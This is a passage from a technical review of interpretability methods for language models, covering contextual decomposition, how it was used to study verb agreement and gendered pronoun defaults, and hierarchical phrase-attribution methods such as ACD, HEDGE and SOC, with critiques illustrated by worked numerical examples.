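To study agreement, Jumelet and colleagues used sentence sets from earlier work led by Yair Lakretz. The simple set puts the verb directly after its subject. In the main set, nounPP, a prepositional phrase with another noun comes between them, as in "The boys near the car greet". Researchers call the second noun an attractor because the verb may agree with it instead of the subject. These sentences fall into four conditions, depending on whether the subject and attractor are singular or plural, so SP means a singular subject with a plural attractor. A third set, namePP, has a person's name in place of the attractor noun.

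They first computed contribution matrices. Each row is an input word, each column is a word whose logit is being explained, and each cell is the row word's inside score divided by the full logit. Averaged over the PS sentences, the plural subject contributed most to the plural verb. In the SP sentences, the subject contributed surprisingly little to the singular verb, and words that carry no grammatical number, such as prepositions and articles, also contributed strongly.

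Dividing by the full logit is a weakness because a logit has no natural zero. A subject that contributes 2 to a logit of 4 has a relative contribution of 50%. Adding 6 to every logit would leave the model's predictions unchanged but reduce the subject's relative contribution to 20%. The matrices are useful for finding a pattern, but the percentages have no fixed meaning.

The accuracy experiment avoids this problem. It compares the inside scores of the two verb forms and counts how often the correct one is higher. Jumelet and colleagues reason that if the choice of verb depends on the subject, accuracy should rise when everything except the subject's part is removed, because this also removes the distracting material.

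| Sentences | Full model | IN (subject) | INTERCEPT\* | ¬INTERCEPT (subject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple, plural | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| nounPP, SS | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| nounPP, SP | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| nounPP, PS | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| nounPP, PP | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| namePP, singular | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
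| namePP, plural | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The prediction holds for plural subjects, where accuracy rises from 92.0% to 100% in the PS condition and from 68.9% to 98.3% when a name intervenes. But accuracy falls for singular subjects in every set except SP. This suggests that the model normally gets some of its support for singular verbs from outside the subject.

The INTERCEPT\* column points to the source of that support. The constants favour the singular verb almost regardless of the sentence, which explains both the 98.8% for SP, where the subject is singular, and the 0.0% for PS, where it is plural.

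Jumelet and colleagues conclude from this that the model uses *default reasoning*, meaning that it predicts a singular verb, the default encoded in its weights, unless the subject provides enough evidence for a plural one.

The last column supports a weaker claim than the paper's, which is that the model has a strong preference for plural verbs without the intercepts. The subject alone still selects the correct singular verb in 60% to 76% of the singular sentences. Part of the shortfall comes from the output intercept, a constant that the final layer adds to each word's logit. ¬INTERCEPT does not remove this constant, which is higher on average for the plural verbs. Without it, accuracy on the singular sets rises to between 83.5% and 90.9%. Singular nouns therefore carry usable evidence of their number in this network, although it is less reliable than the evidence from plural nouns, which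 score close to 100% with or without the output intercept.

### "He" and "she"

Accuracy is less useful for pronouns. Both "he" and "she" can correctly follow "The father likes the woman, because", so the model's output alone cannot show whether it connected the pronoun to the right person. GCD can at least show which earlier words contributed to each pronoun.

Jumelet and colleagues built two collections of sentences from the templates of WinoBias, a test set for gender stereotypes. The first uses words for people whose gender is explicit, such as "king" and "bride", and the second uses stereotypically male or female jobs, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each collection has 500 sentences for every combination of a male or female subject and object.

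When the nouns had explicit gender, male nouns contributed more to "he" and female nouns more to "she", so the model seems to connect pronouns to people of the matching gender. The connection looked stronger for female nouns, but some of that may be due to the measure, which subtracts the relative contribution to "she" from the relative contribution to "he". If a noun adds 3 to both logits, and these are 12 for "he" and 10 for "she", the result is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, so the noun appears to favour "she" even though it contributes equally to both.

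The output intercepts differ in this direction, at 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". If nothing else distinguishes the two words, this difference of 1.66 gives odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of "he". The next table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scores higher. The figures in brackets leave out the output intercepts.

| Subject and object | Full model | Subject only | Object only | INTERCEPT\* |
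|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: male, male | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 (97.8) | 100 (93.2) |
| Explicit: male, female | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 47.2 (0.8) | 100 (96.0) |
| Explicit: female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 100 (97.2) | 100 (98.0) |
| Explicit: female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 88.8 (1.2) | 100 (92.2) |
| Stereotyped: male, male | 100 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (88.0) |
| Stereotyped: female, female | 84.6 | 92.8 (75.6) | 97.4 (84.0) | 100 (89.2) |

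When both people are explicitly female, a female subject almost always pushes towards "she", but in 77.2% of the sentences the push is smaller than the 1.66 advantage of "he". The contributions of the whole sentence outweigh that advantage in nearly every case. With two stereotypically female jobs, the model still scores "he" higher 84.6% of the time, and the subject's contribution usually favours "he" even without the output intercepts. Stereotypically male jobs behave like explicitly male nouns, so the model seems to have learned the gender stereotype for male jobs but not for female ones.

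Jumelet and colleagues again see a default, this time masculine. The bracketed figures in the last column are their best evidence that it does not come only from the final layer, because the constants inside the network also favour "he" in at least 84.8% of the sentences in every condition.

### Does the default follow word frequency?

Word frequency could explain the model's default for gender, because "he" is nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, close to the odds implied by the output intercepts. It does not explain the default for number, because the gate constants favour the singular even though the plural forms of the verbs in the test sentences were more than five times as frequent as the singular forms.

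However, the verb counts may not measure how often subjects are plural. English uses "greet" in "the boys greet", but also in "I greet", "to greet" and "will greet", so a count of the form includes many sentences with no plural subject. The output intercept responds to how often the form appears. The inner constants might instead reflect how often a *noun* is singular, or how easily the network can treat plurality as something added to a noun. Jumelet and colleagues conclude only that frequency does not directly determine the default, and note that testing this properly would take more models.

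### What happens when the intercept moves

Murdoch and colleagues put the intercept first, but Jumelet and colleagues average over all orderings, arguing that a constant that always comes first tends to receive too much credit.

The gate from the previous section shows the size of the effect. With the intercept first, the shares were 0.231 for the intercept (leaving aside the constant 0.5), 0.301 for the phrase and −0.151 for the context. Averaging over all six orderings changes them to 0.177, 0.368 and −0.164. The intercept's share falls by about a quarter, and the phrase's rises by about a fifth.

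That modest difference is repeated in every gate at every word, and the paper's appendix shows what it does to the accuracies.

| Sentences | IN, intercept first | IN, all orderings | ¬INTERCEPT, intercept first | ¬INTERCEPT, all orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 100 | 73.3 | 7.7 | 69.7 |
| Simple, plural | 100 | 100 | 65.7 | 100 |
| nounPP, SP | 91.7 | 90.3 | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| nounPP, PS | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |

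On simple singular sentences, ¬INTERCEPT rises from 7.7% to 69.7%, although the network, the sentences and the interaction set are the same in both cases. A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that the subject, without the constants, is useless for choosing a singular verb, while one who saw only the second would conclude that it is usually enough.

Jumelet and colleagues discovered the effect after their paper had been reviewed, and they report both versions. They say their conclusions held, which is true in one respect, since removing the intercept terms hurts singular sentences more than plural ones in both versions. But the gap shrinks from 58 points to 30 in the simple sentences and from 68 to 40 between SP and PS.

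In the IN column, when the intercept comes first, the subject's own part gets all the simple singular sentences right, so there is no sign that the model needs support from elsewhere. With all orderings, accuracy falls to 73.3%, which suggests that it does. Changing from intercept-first to all orderings therefore weakens the evidence for the default from ¬INTERCEPT but strengthens the evidence from IN.

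The lowest figures may have a simple explanation. If most of a gate's value comes from the intercept, removing every intercept product leaves very little in β. The output intercepts then determine the comparison, and they favour the plural. On this account, 7.7% would reflect how little β contains and would provide little evidence about how the model represents singular nouns.

### The same method on retrained networks

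Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, trained four new language models and applied GCD to them. For both English and Dutch, they trained one LSTM of the same design as Gulordava's and one SHA-RNN, which adds a single attention step to an LSTM. For each sentence set, they compared how often the model gave the correct verb the higher score with how often the subject contributed more to the correct verb than to the wrong one.

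On simple English sentences, the SHA-RNN chose the correct verb for 94.0% of singular subjects and 99.3% of plural subjects. According to GCD, the subject contributed more to the correct verb than to the wrong one in 93.3% of singular cases but only 11.7% of plural ones. Nearly every subject therefore appeared to favour the singular verb, even when the model correctly chose the plural. These lopsided scores could come from the new rules needed to split the attention step and the normalisation around it.

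The LSTMs needed no new rules, and the English LSTM's results also differ from those of 2019. A plural subject contributed more to the plural verb in only 35.7% of simple sentences, compared with 100% under IN in the earlier study. The model was right on only 43.7% of sentences such as "The boy thinks that the mother at the cars misses", which have a singular subject and a plural attractor in the embedded clause, but the subject's contribution favoured the correct verb in 94.0% of them. When both nouns were plural, the model was right every time, and the subject's contribution favoured the correct verb in 65.7% of sentences. The attributions lean towards the singular here, although the model's errors lean towards the plural.

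Kersten and colleagues found no singular bias in their accuracy figures that would explain such attributions, and they leave the cause open. The results weaken any argument that infers a default directly from GCD scores, since the scores can show a preference for singular verbs that is absent from the model's behavior.

### Can regrouping terms show a cause?

Jumelet and colleagues describe the plural results as showing "a strong causal relation between plural subjects and verbs". But GCD does not change the sentence or any of the network's states. It runs the network once and splits the resulting sum into an inside part and an outside part. The network never ran without the outside part, and if it had, later gates would have taken different values. Accuracy computed from the inside part therefore depends on how the sum is split as well as on the network, which is why it can change by 62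 points when only the orderings change.

The study's results for the full model are closer to an experiment. The model scores 100% on simple sentences with either singular or plural subjects, so replacing one kind of subject with the other changes the verb. This is good evidence that the subject's number matters causally, for singular subjects as much as for plural ones. But it cannot identify a default, as a small calculation shows.

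Suppose a model gives the correct verb a logit advantage of 3 after singular subjects and 5 after plural subjects (invented numbers). One possibility is that nouns carry two opposite marks, each worth 4, and that the model leans towards plural verbs by 1:

$$4 - 1 = 3 \text{ (singular)}, \qquad 4 + 1 = 5 \text{ (plural)}$$

Another is that singular nouns carry no mark, the model favours singular verbs by 3, and a plural mark adds 8 in the other direction:

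$$3 = 3 \text{ (singular)}, \qquad 8 - 3 = 5 \text{ (plural)}$$

Both accounts fit perfectly. The first describes a model with a slight plural bias, and the second describes a model with a singular default. To tell them apart, one has to remove the mark from a noun without replacing it with the opposite mark, and see which verb the model produces. The first account predicts a plural verb and the second a singular one.

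### Agreement in transformers

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, did intervene, swapping "author" for "authors" in prompts for GPT-2 and measuring how the odds between the two verb forms changed. If $G_{sg}$ and $G_{pl}$ are the odds of the correct verb against the wrong one after a singular and a plural subject, their total effect works out as

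$$\text{TE} = G_{sg} \cdot G_{pl} - 1$$

Swapping the two odds doesn't change the result of this formula, so it can't be used to detect a default. They therefore compared the odds separately and found them higher for plural subjects in every sentence structure, whether other nearby nouns were singular or plural. They suggest this is because GPT-2 treats plural verbs as defaults, and they cite Jumelet and colleagues for the same finding in LSTMs. The citation is mistaken, because the 2019 study found a singular default. The higher odds for plural subjects are compatible with either account in the calculation above.

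In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues had analysed. They used sentences with one clause nested in another, like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". All five models made more errors when the verb had to agree with a singular noun. Italian LSTMs had shown the opposite pattern in earlier work. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the verb form with the extra marking is harder, which is the singular in English ("holds") and the plural in Italian.

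A bias toward plural verbs also appears early in training. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from scratch and tested them every 100 steps. Accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply at first while accuracy on singular verbs fell. The bias later disappeared in simple sentences but lasted throughout training in questions and relative clauses. Perhaps a model first learns that forms such as "greet" are common and only later learns when to use "greets", but the researchers did not vary word frequency to test this.

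These results concern which verb models produce more easily, whereas default reasoning is a claim about what happens when the noun provides no evidence. On that question, the findings mostly point to the singular. *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) tested models on nouns they had seen only a few times in training. In ordinary sentences, the models generally scored higher when such a noun was singular. Two models that had also learned from grammatical structure overcame this bias with enough examples, but a plain LSTM was as biased after 100 examples as after two. When the verb came first, the results were less clear, and if anything the models scored higher on plural nouns. That would fit a singular base form, since "is" would then create a weaker expectation of a singular noun than "are" does of a plural one.

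In the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are", the plural attractor "cabinets" makes "are" less surprising to a model than it would be after "The key to the cabinet". Across a range of transformers, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that this effect was about 2.4 bits for singular subjects and 2.0 bits smaller for plural subjects with singular attractors. This difference would be expected if plural nouns carry an active mark and singular nouns carry little or none.

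The most direct test is to remove the plural mark from a noun and see which verb form the model produces. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did this mainly with Pythia-70m, a small open transformer. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few "features" from a long learned list. Some features appeared on plural nouns but not on singular ones. When such a feature on a plural subject was set to its value on the singular counterpart, the model produced singular verbs. Raising the feature on a singular subject pushed the model towards plural verbs, but less effectively, and changing the corresponding singular features had weaker effects overall. They conclude that number is *privative* in this model, meaning that plural is marked and singular is the absence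 of that mark, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

This evidence supports a singular default much better than the 2019 decomposition could, and it comes from a different architecture, but it is not conclusive. Plural nouns in Pythia carry several number features, so changing one of them might be enough to remove a plural but not to create one. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that an intervention can mislead. One feature reliably produced plural verbs when they forced it to a high value at the end of a prompt such as "The dogs that the woman sees". Without the intervention, its strength followed the number of the noun in the *embedded* clause, so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree with "dogs". Researchers therefore also have to check ordinary sentences to learn whether the model uses a feature the way an intervention suggests.

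The evidence for the masculine default is weaker. Vig and colleagues (2020) traced gender bias to particular neurons and attention heads, using the kind of analysis that Finlayson and colleagues later applied to agreement. But finding the components that carry a bias does not show what a model does without any evidence of gender. A test equivalent to the one for number would remove the feminine features from "nun" and check whether the model returns to "he", as it returned to "is" after the plural features were removed from "men".

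## Can important phrases be found without naming them first?

Contextual decomposition and its generalised version score a phrase that somebody has already chosen. The choice is easy in a test sentence about boys near a car, where the researcher knows which noun matters, but much harder in an ordinary film review. A forty-word review contains 820 phrases of consecutive words, and about a trillion groups of words if gaps are allowed. Even if a computer could score them all, the list would be too long to learn from. A search method therefore has to decide which groups to score and which of those to show.

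### Building phrases from single words

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds longer phrases from single words. In the paper's toy example, "not very good", ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative. The result is a tree with a score at every node, which shows where the sentiment changed.

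ACD also had to work on networks other than LSTMs, including convolutional networks for images. Many of these use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Singh and colleagues first extended the original averaging rule to such networks, but it performed poorly on deep image classifiers, so they changed two rules. At a ReLU, the phrase now receives what its own input would produce alone, and the context receives the remainder:

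$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

At a matrix step, they divide the intercept $b$ between the two parts in proportion to their size:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\, b$$

Suppose a ReLU receives 2 from the phrase and −3 from the context, so it outputs 0. The new rule assigns 2 to the phrase and −2 to the context, whereas averaging over both orders would assign 1 and −1. Under the new rule, the phrase's share doesn't depend on what the context adds at that step, but units that output 0 can contribute large scores that cancel.

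The search keeps a queue of candidate phrases, ordered by priority. At the start, the candidates are the single words and their priorities are their decomposition scores. In each round, the algorithm takes every candidate whose priority is within 90% of the highest, adds it to the tree, and creates new candidates by extending it by one adjacent word. With priorities of 1.00, 0.93 and 0.60, the first two candidates would enter the tree. The search ends when it has selected every word. (The pseudocode describes the 90% as a percentile, which would select different candidates, so anyone rewriting the method has to pick a reading.)

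Singh and colleagues set an extended phrase's priority to its score minus the score of the phrase it grew from, and they call this difference an interaction score. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes it as the combined group's score minus those of "the original groups", which sounds like the interaction surplus. But the 2018 procedure does not subtract the added word's own score. If "great" scores 0.9, "fun" 0.6 and "great fun" 1.5 (invented numbers), the surplus is zero, but extending "great" to "great fun" has a priority of 0.6. A strong word can therefore join a phrase without interacting with it, so a reader has to compare each node with its parts before concluding that the network combined them.

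The trees can still suggest where a prediction went wrong. For one negative review, the LSTM gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase about the film failing to rise above the ordinary. Joining the two phrases produced a positive score, which led Singh and colleagues to suspect that the network had learned a wrong interaction between them.

In a test of ACD, eleven graduate students who had each taken a machine learning class saw explanations from two models and had to pick the more accurate model. For text, the better model was an LSTM with 85.8% accuracy, and the worse one was the same network with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy to 79.8%. Each question showed two reviews, one that only the first model classified correctly and one that only the second did, so the students could not just choose whichever model was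 right.

With the film reviews, students did better than guessing only when they used ACD or plain CD. ACD significantly outperformed integrated gradients and occlusion, which is leave-one-out applied to groups of words, but its advantage over CD was not significant. Since CD shows students similar scores without the tree, the study provides no good evidence that the tree helped with text. The study was also small. Each student answered three questions per method, for a total of 33 answers per method.

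In a second task, the students ranked the explanations by how much they increased trust in a prediction. ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three methods on the film reviews. But a ranking by trust measures how convincing an explanation is, and the students could not tell whether the tree matched the LSTM's calculation.

### Splitting the text at its weakest point

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, search in the other direction. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and cuts it in two where the words on either side interact least. It then compares every possible cut across all the pieces, cuts where the interaction is weakest, and repeats this until only single words remain. HEDGE needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any text classifier.

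To measure the interaction across a cut, HEDGE uses the four-term subtraction from the worked example of "not interesting". For a left piece $l$, a right piece $r$ and a set $S$ of other pieces that stay in the text, it computes

$$\Delta(l,r,S) = f(S\cup\{l,r\}) - f(S\cup\{l\}) - f(S\cup\{r\}) + f(S)$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class when padding replaces everything else. It averages $\Delta$ over the possible sets $S$, because two phrases may interact differently depending on what surrounds them. The number of sets doubles with every extra piece, so Chen and colleagues include only two neighbouring pieces.

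Taken literally, HEDGE's formula cuts where this average is lowest, which may not be where it is closest to zero. In the earlier example, "superb" and "excellent" had a surplus of −0.6 because they were partly redundant. HEDGE would therefore separate this interacting pair before two words that did not interact at all.

Chen and colleagues also tried using their interaction score to build phrases from the bottom up, but this worked less well. For "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up version did not connect "waste" with "good" until the last step, while the top-down version found "waste of good" at an intermediate step. They explain that starting from single words gives the search many more pieces to consider, so the approximate interaction scores contain larger errors, and an early mistake affects every later merge.

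One test compared HEDGE with ACD by scattering the words of each method's most important phrase at random through the review and recording how far the LSTM's confidence fell. On the SST film reviews, it fell by 2.0 percentage points for HEDGE and 1.5 for ACD, and on longer reviews from IMDB by 5.0 and 3.8. These differences are small and may partly reflect phrase length, since scattering more words disturbs a review more. In another test, nine people tried to guess the LSTM's prediction from each method's top phrase, which was limited to five words. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE and 68% with ACD.

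The paper's visual comparison is harder to interpret. For a negative review that the LSTM had labelled positive, HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, while ACD did the reverse. Chen and colleagues call the ACD scores incorrect. But the LSTM misclassified the review, so it may have processed those words incorrectly too, and their ordinary meaning cannot show which explanation is faithful to the model. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, repeats a similar comparison from the same work, in which HEDGE attributes an LSTM's error to a missed interaction between "never" and "fails". That could well be the cause, but the evidence for it is the HEDGE diagram itself.

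### Words that are not next to each other

ACD and HEDGE group only adjacent words into phrases. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, call this limit the connecting rule and argue that it suits human reading habits better than it suits transformers, whose attention can relate any two positions directly. In one of their examples, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The important words are "available" in the first sentence and "has a" in the second, but under the connecting rule they can be in the same cluster only if it also contains every word between them.

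Their own method can merge any two clusters, and it picks the pair for which removing one cluster changes the other's score most. To compare it with other methods, they deleted or padded the 10% or 20% of words that each method scored highest and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. With BERT, a pre-trained transformer, the average fall over two tasks was 62.8 points for their method, 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD.

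These methods differ in many ways, so it is fairer to compare Ju and colleagues' method with a version of it that restores the connecting rule. The version with the rule did consistently worse on both tasks. The improvement therefore seems to come at least partly from allowing gaps, although the test removes individual words and does not check whether the clusters match real interactions.

Allowing gaps makes the search slower and its output less tidy. According to *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the computation required by Ju and colleagues' approach grows with the cube of the text's length. *PE* is about six times faster than one version of that approach, but it builds its tree partly from trained projections that recover grammar and sentiment from the model's word vectors. This reintroduces a linguistic hypothesis into a method meant to discover the groups. *Explaining Interactions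 Between Text Spans* (2023) instead looks for clusters of strongly linked words in pairs of texts, such as a claim and its evidence, and reports "modest success". The spans it finds may begin or end in the middle of a phrase.

More recent methods can search much longer inputs. *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000 words or other input features by assuming that only a few of the possible groups matter. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler, Agarwal and colleagues need about a tenth as many model runs because they also use a second pattern: when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. They removed one member from each of the strongest interactions in a set of examples, and on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

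This regularity also matters for ACD, which reaches a long phrase only through shorter ones that already looked promising. But the 80% figure somewhat overstates the regularity, because the list includes single words, and a single word passes the test whenever the constant term is on the list. The search also still takes a lot of computation. At the largest setting Butler and colleagues tested, a 300-word review would need about 20,000 runs of the model.

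### Should a phrase keep the same score in every context?

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue that CD and ACD give phrases the wrong kind of score for guiding a search. If the score for "interesting" already includes some of the effect of "not", subtracting it from the score for "not interesting" gives the wrong surplus. They therefore require *context independence*: a phrase should receive the same score in every text that contains it. Their code is the INK Lab repository described earlier.

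CD does not meet this requirement, because its rule for activation functions averages over orders in which the context sometimes comes first. In the earlier example, a tanh received 2 from the phrase and −1 from the context, and the phrase's share was 1.244. If we change the context's input to 0 and leave the phrase alone, the share becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(2) + \tanh(2+0) - \tanh(0)\big] = 0.964$$

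The phrase has not changed, but it has lost 0.280, the half of the surplus that averaging had credited to it.

ACD solves the problem at a ReLU, but the problem returns at a matrix step because ACD divides the intercept between the phrase and its context in proportion to the absolute sizes of their contributions. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 and the intercept is 1. If the context contributes −1, the phrase receives two thirds of the intercept, for a total of 2.667. If the context contributes −3, the phrase receives two fifths, for a total of 2.4.

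### Averaging over sampled contexts

Jin and colleagues propose repeatedly replacing the words around the phrase, measuring the phrase's effect each time, and averaging the results. The replacements have to look like real text, so they come from a language model trained on the classifier's training data. In the main experiments, they replaced the 10 words adjacent to the phrase and drew 20 samples. They present two versions of this method.

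Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps the layer-by-layer split of CD but changes the rule for activation functions. It records the input $h$ that each activation function receives in the sampled texts, and gives the phrase the average change that its own part makes:

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h}\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h-\beta)\big]$$

Here σ stands for any activation function. Suppose the phrase again contributes 2 to the input of a tanh, and three sampled contexts contribute −1, 0 and +1. The phrase then changes the output by 1.523, 0.964 and 0.233, and its share is the average, 0.907. This share stays the same whichever of these contexts the real review contains, whereas the CD shares would be 1.244, 0.964 and 0.599 respectively.

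SCD treats the LSTM's multiplications in the same way, which changes the choice of interaction set. It now assigns products of phrase and context to the phrase, but computes them with typical contexts instead of the real one.

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) does without the split altogether. It removes the phrase from each sampled text and averages the fall in the model's score $s$:

$$\phi(p,x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\hat{x}_\delta}\Big[s\big(x_{-\delta};\,\hat{x}_\delta\big) - s\big(x_{-\{\delta,p\}};\,\hat{x}_\delta;\,0_p\big)\Big]$$

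In this formula, $p$ is the phrase, $x_{-\delta}$ is the review without the words next to the phrase, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a sampled replacement for those words, and $0_p$ is padding in place of the phrase. Both terms use the same replacement, so they differ only in the phrase. SOC works on any model. Each phrase takes 40 runs when K is 20.

In Network A from the first example, removing "interesting" from "not interesting" gave an effect of −0.4. Suppose the language model generates "was", "really" and "not" as the word before it, and "interesting" changes the score by 0.8, 1.1 and −0.4 in those three contexts (the 1.1 is new and also invented). Its SOC score is the average, +0.5, which seems closer to the word's usual effect.

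Both methods only approximate context independence. Words more than ten places away stay unchanged, and the language model uses them as input when it generates replacements. The score also depends on the choice of language model, because a different one would generate different neighbours.

### Agreement with human labels

SST has human sentiment labels for phrases as well as whole reviews. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM and fine-tuned BERT without the phrase labels, then tested each method by correlating its phrase scores with those labels.

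| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion in the original context | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| Phrase fed in alone | 0.489 | 0.559 |
| GradSHAP (adds up word scores) | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| CD | 0.307 | 0.473 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 |

SOC clearly leads on BERT, and both sampling methods do much better than CD and ACD. The other results in the table support the theory less well. GradSHAP adds up word scores and depends on context, so it has neither of the properties that Jin and colleagues ask for, yet it almost equals SCD on BERT. On the LSTM, feeding in the phrase alone, without sampling or a second model, gives 0.559, compared with 0.565 for SOC.

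The low ACD figure for the LSTM (0.186) may come from a mismatch between two versions of ACD's rules. Jin and colleagues describe ACD as assigning the phrase σ(β) at every activation function, but Singh, Ha and Yu state that rule for ReLU and refer readers to the original CD rules for sigmoid and tanh. At a sigmoid gate, σ(β) would assign a phrase 0.5 even if its input were zero. The figure is therefore weak evidence against the version of ACD that Singh and colleagues used on their own LSTM.

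Another problem is that agreement with these labels measures plausibility, as in Murdoch and colleagues' tests. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) considers such human-facing measures insufficient on their own. The test also favours one side of the dispute, because SST gives a phrase the same label wherever it occurs. A method would therefore score lower for faithfully reporting how a model's use of the phrase changes from review to review.

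A second table in the paper's appendix allows a rough check of how much variation between contexts contributes to CD's low figures. Jin and colleagues averaged each method's scores over every occurrence of a word or phrase in the test set. If this variation were the main cause, averaging should have raised CD's figures a lot. On BERT, CD's phrase correlation rose only from 0.307 to 0.376, compared with 0.671 for SOC after the same averaging. Averaging cannot help the many long phrases that occur only once, but the result suggests that CD has other difficulties with BERT.

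Feeding in the phrase alone is completely context-independent, but it can fail. Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM on the ordinary reviews plus isolated words with their labels reversed. It classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlation for single words fed in alone fell to −0.38, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60. The network's output for isolated words no longer reflected how it processed words in reviews. HEDGE has a similar weakness, because it uses interactions to decide where to split the text but scores each resulting phrase by the model's output for that phrase alone.

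### What the average leaves out

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes the task one of *global* explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. Someone who asks why the model rejected a particular review wants to know how "interesting" affected the score in that review. In Network A, it lowered the score by 0.4, so an SOC score of +0.5 would answer that question poorly. Jumelet and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately let context-driven gates affect β so that they could follow what the subject contributed in a given sentence.

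A defender of SOC can reply that the context's effect still appears one level higher in the tree, as the difference between the score of "not interesting" and the scores of its two words, and that this is more informative than including it in the score of "interesting". This works well when the interacting words are neighbours, but less well when they are far apart. PE gives the example "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", where "even" changes the effect of "sorrow" from four words away. In a tree of unbroken phrases, their interaction first appears in the score of "Even in moments of sorrow", mixed with whatever the other words add.

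An analyst can compute both scores, and Jin and colleagues suggest combining explanations of different kinds. The effect of "interesting" is −0.4 in its real context and +0.5 on average, so this context lowers it by 0.9. A large gap like this indicates that the model is using the word in an unusual way, even when the search never grouped that word with whatever changed its effect.

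## How is the split between phrase and context made in transformers?

Murdoch and colleagues wrote their rules for LSTMs, which have no attention step. A transformer needs a rule for attention, because attention is where it combines information from different positions. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) provide one in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*. Like the LSTM rules, their method, CD-T, carries an inside part β and an outside part γ through the network. It can start from a word or from an internal component, such as one of the parallel attention heads in each layer. They revised the method in 2025, and the two versions treat attention differently enough to change what a phrase gets credit for.

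### From linear layers to attention

At a linear layer, CD-T follows the ACD rule, which multiplies both parts by the weight matrix and splits the intercept between them in proportion to their sizes. A part that is zero receives none of the intercept. A position outside the phrase starts with a β of zero, so its β stays zero until attention adds a contribution from the phrase.

In an attention head, position $i$ has a query $q_i$, and each position $j$ it can read has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head computes a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights:

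$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij}), \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The 2024 version splits only the values, so the inside part of the output is $\sum_j a_{ij}\beta_j^v$. Hsu and colleagues explain that they could have split the weights too, but that the simpler rule was easier to implement and gave reliable results. Murdoch and colleagues had left the LSTM's output gate whole for a similar reason.

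The 2025 version splits the weights as well. It computes inside scores from inside queries and inside keys only, turns them into inside weights with softmax, and applies these to the inside values:

$$\beta_{ij}^s = \frac{\beta_i^q \cdot \beta_j^k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \beta_{ij}^a = \mathrm{softmax}_j(\beta_{ij}^s), \qquad \beta_i^y = \sum_j \beta_{ij}^a\,\beta_j^v$$

Everything else goes to γ. This includes every product of an inside query with an outside key, or the reverse.

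### Why the inside weights are never zero

Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so the inside weights form a complete distribution over the positions, however little the phrase contributes to the scores. The network's real weights also sum to 1. The outside weights are the real weights minus the inside weights, so they sum to 0, and some are negative unless the two distributions are identical. They are therefore corrections to the inside weights and cannot be read as the context's share of the attention.

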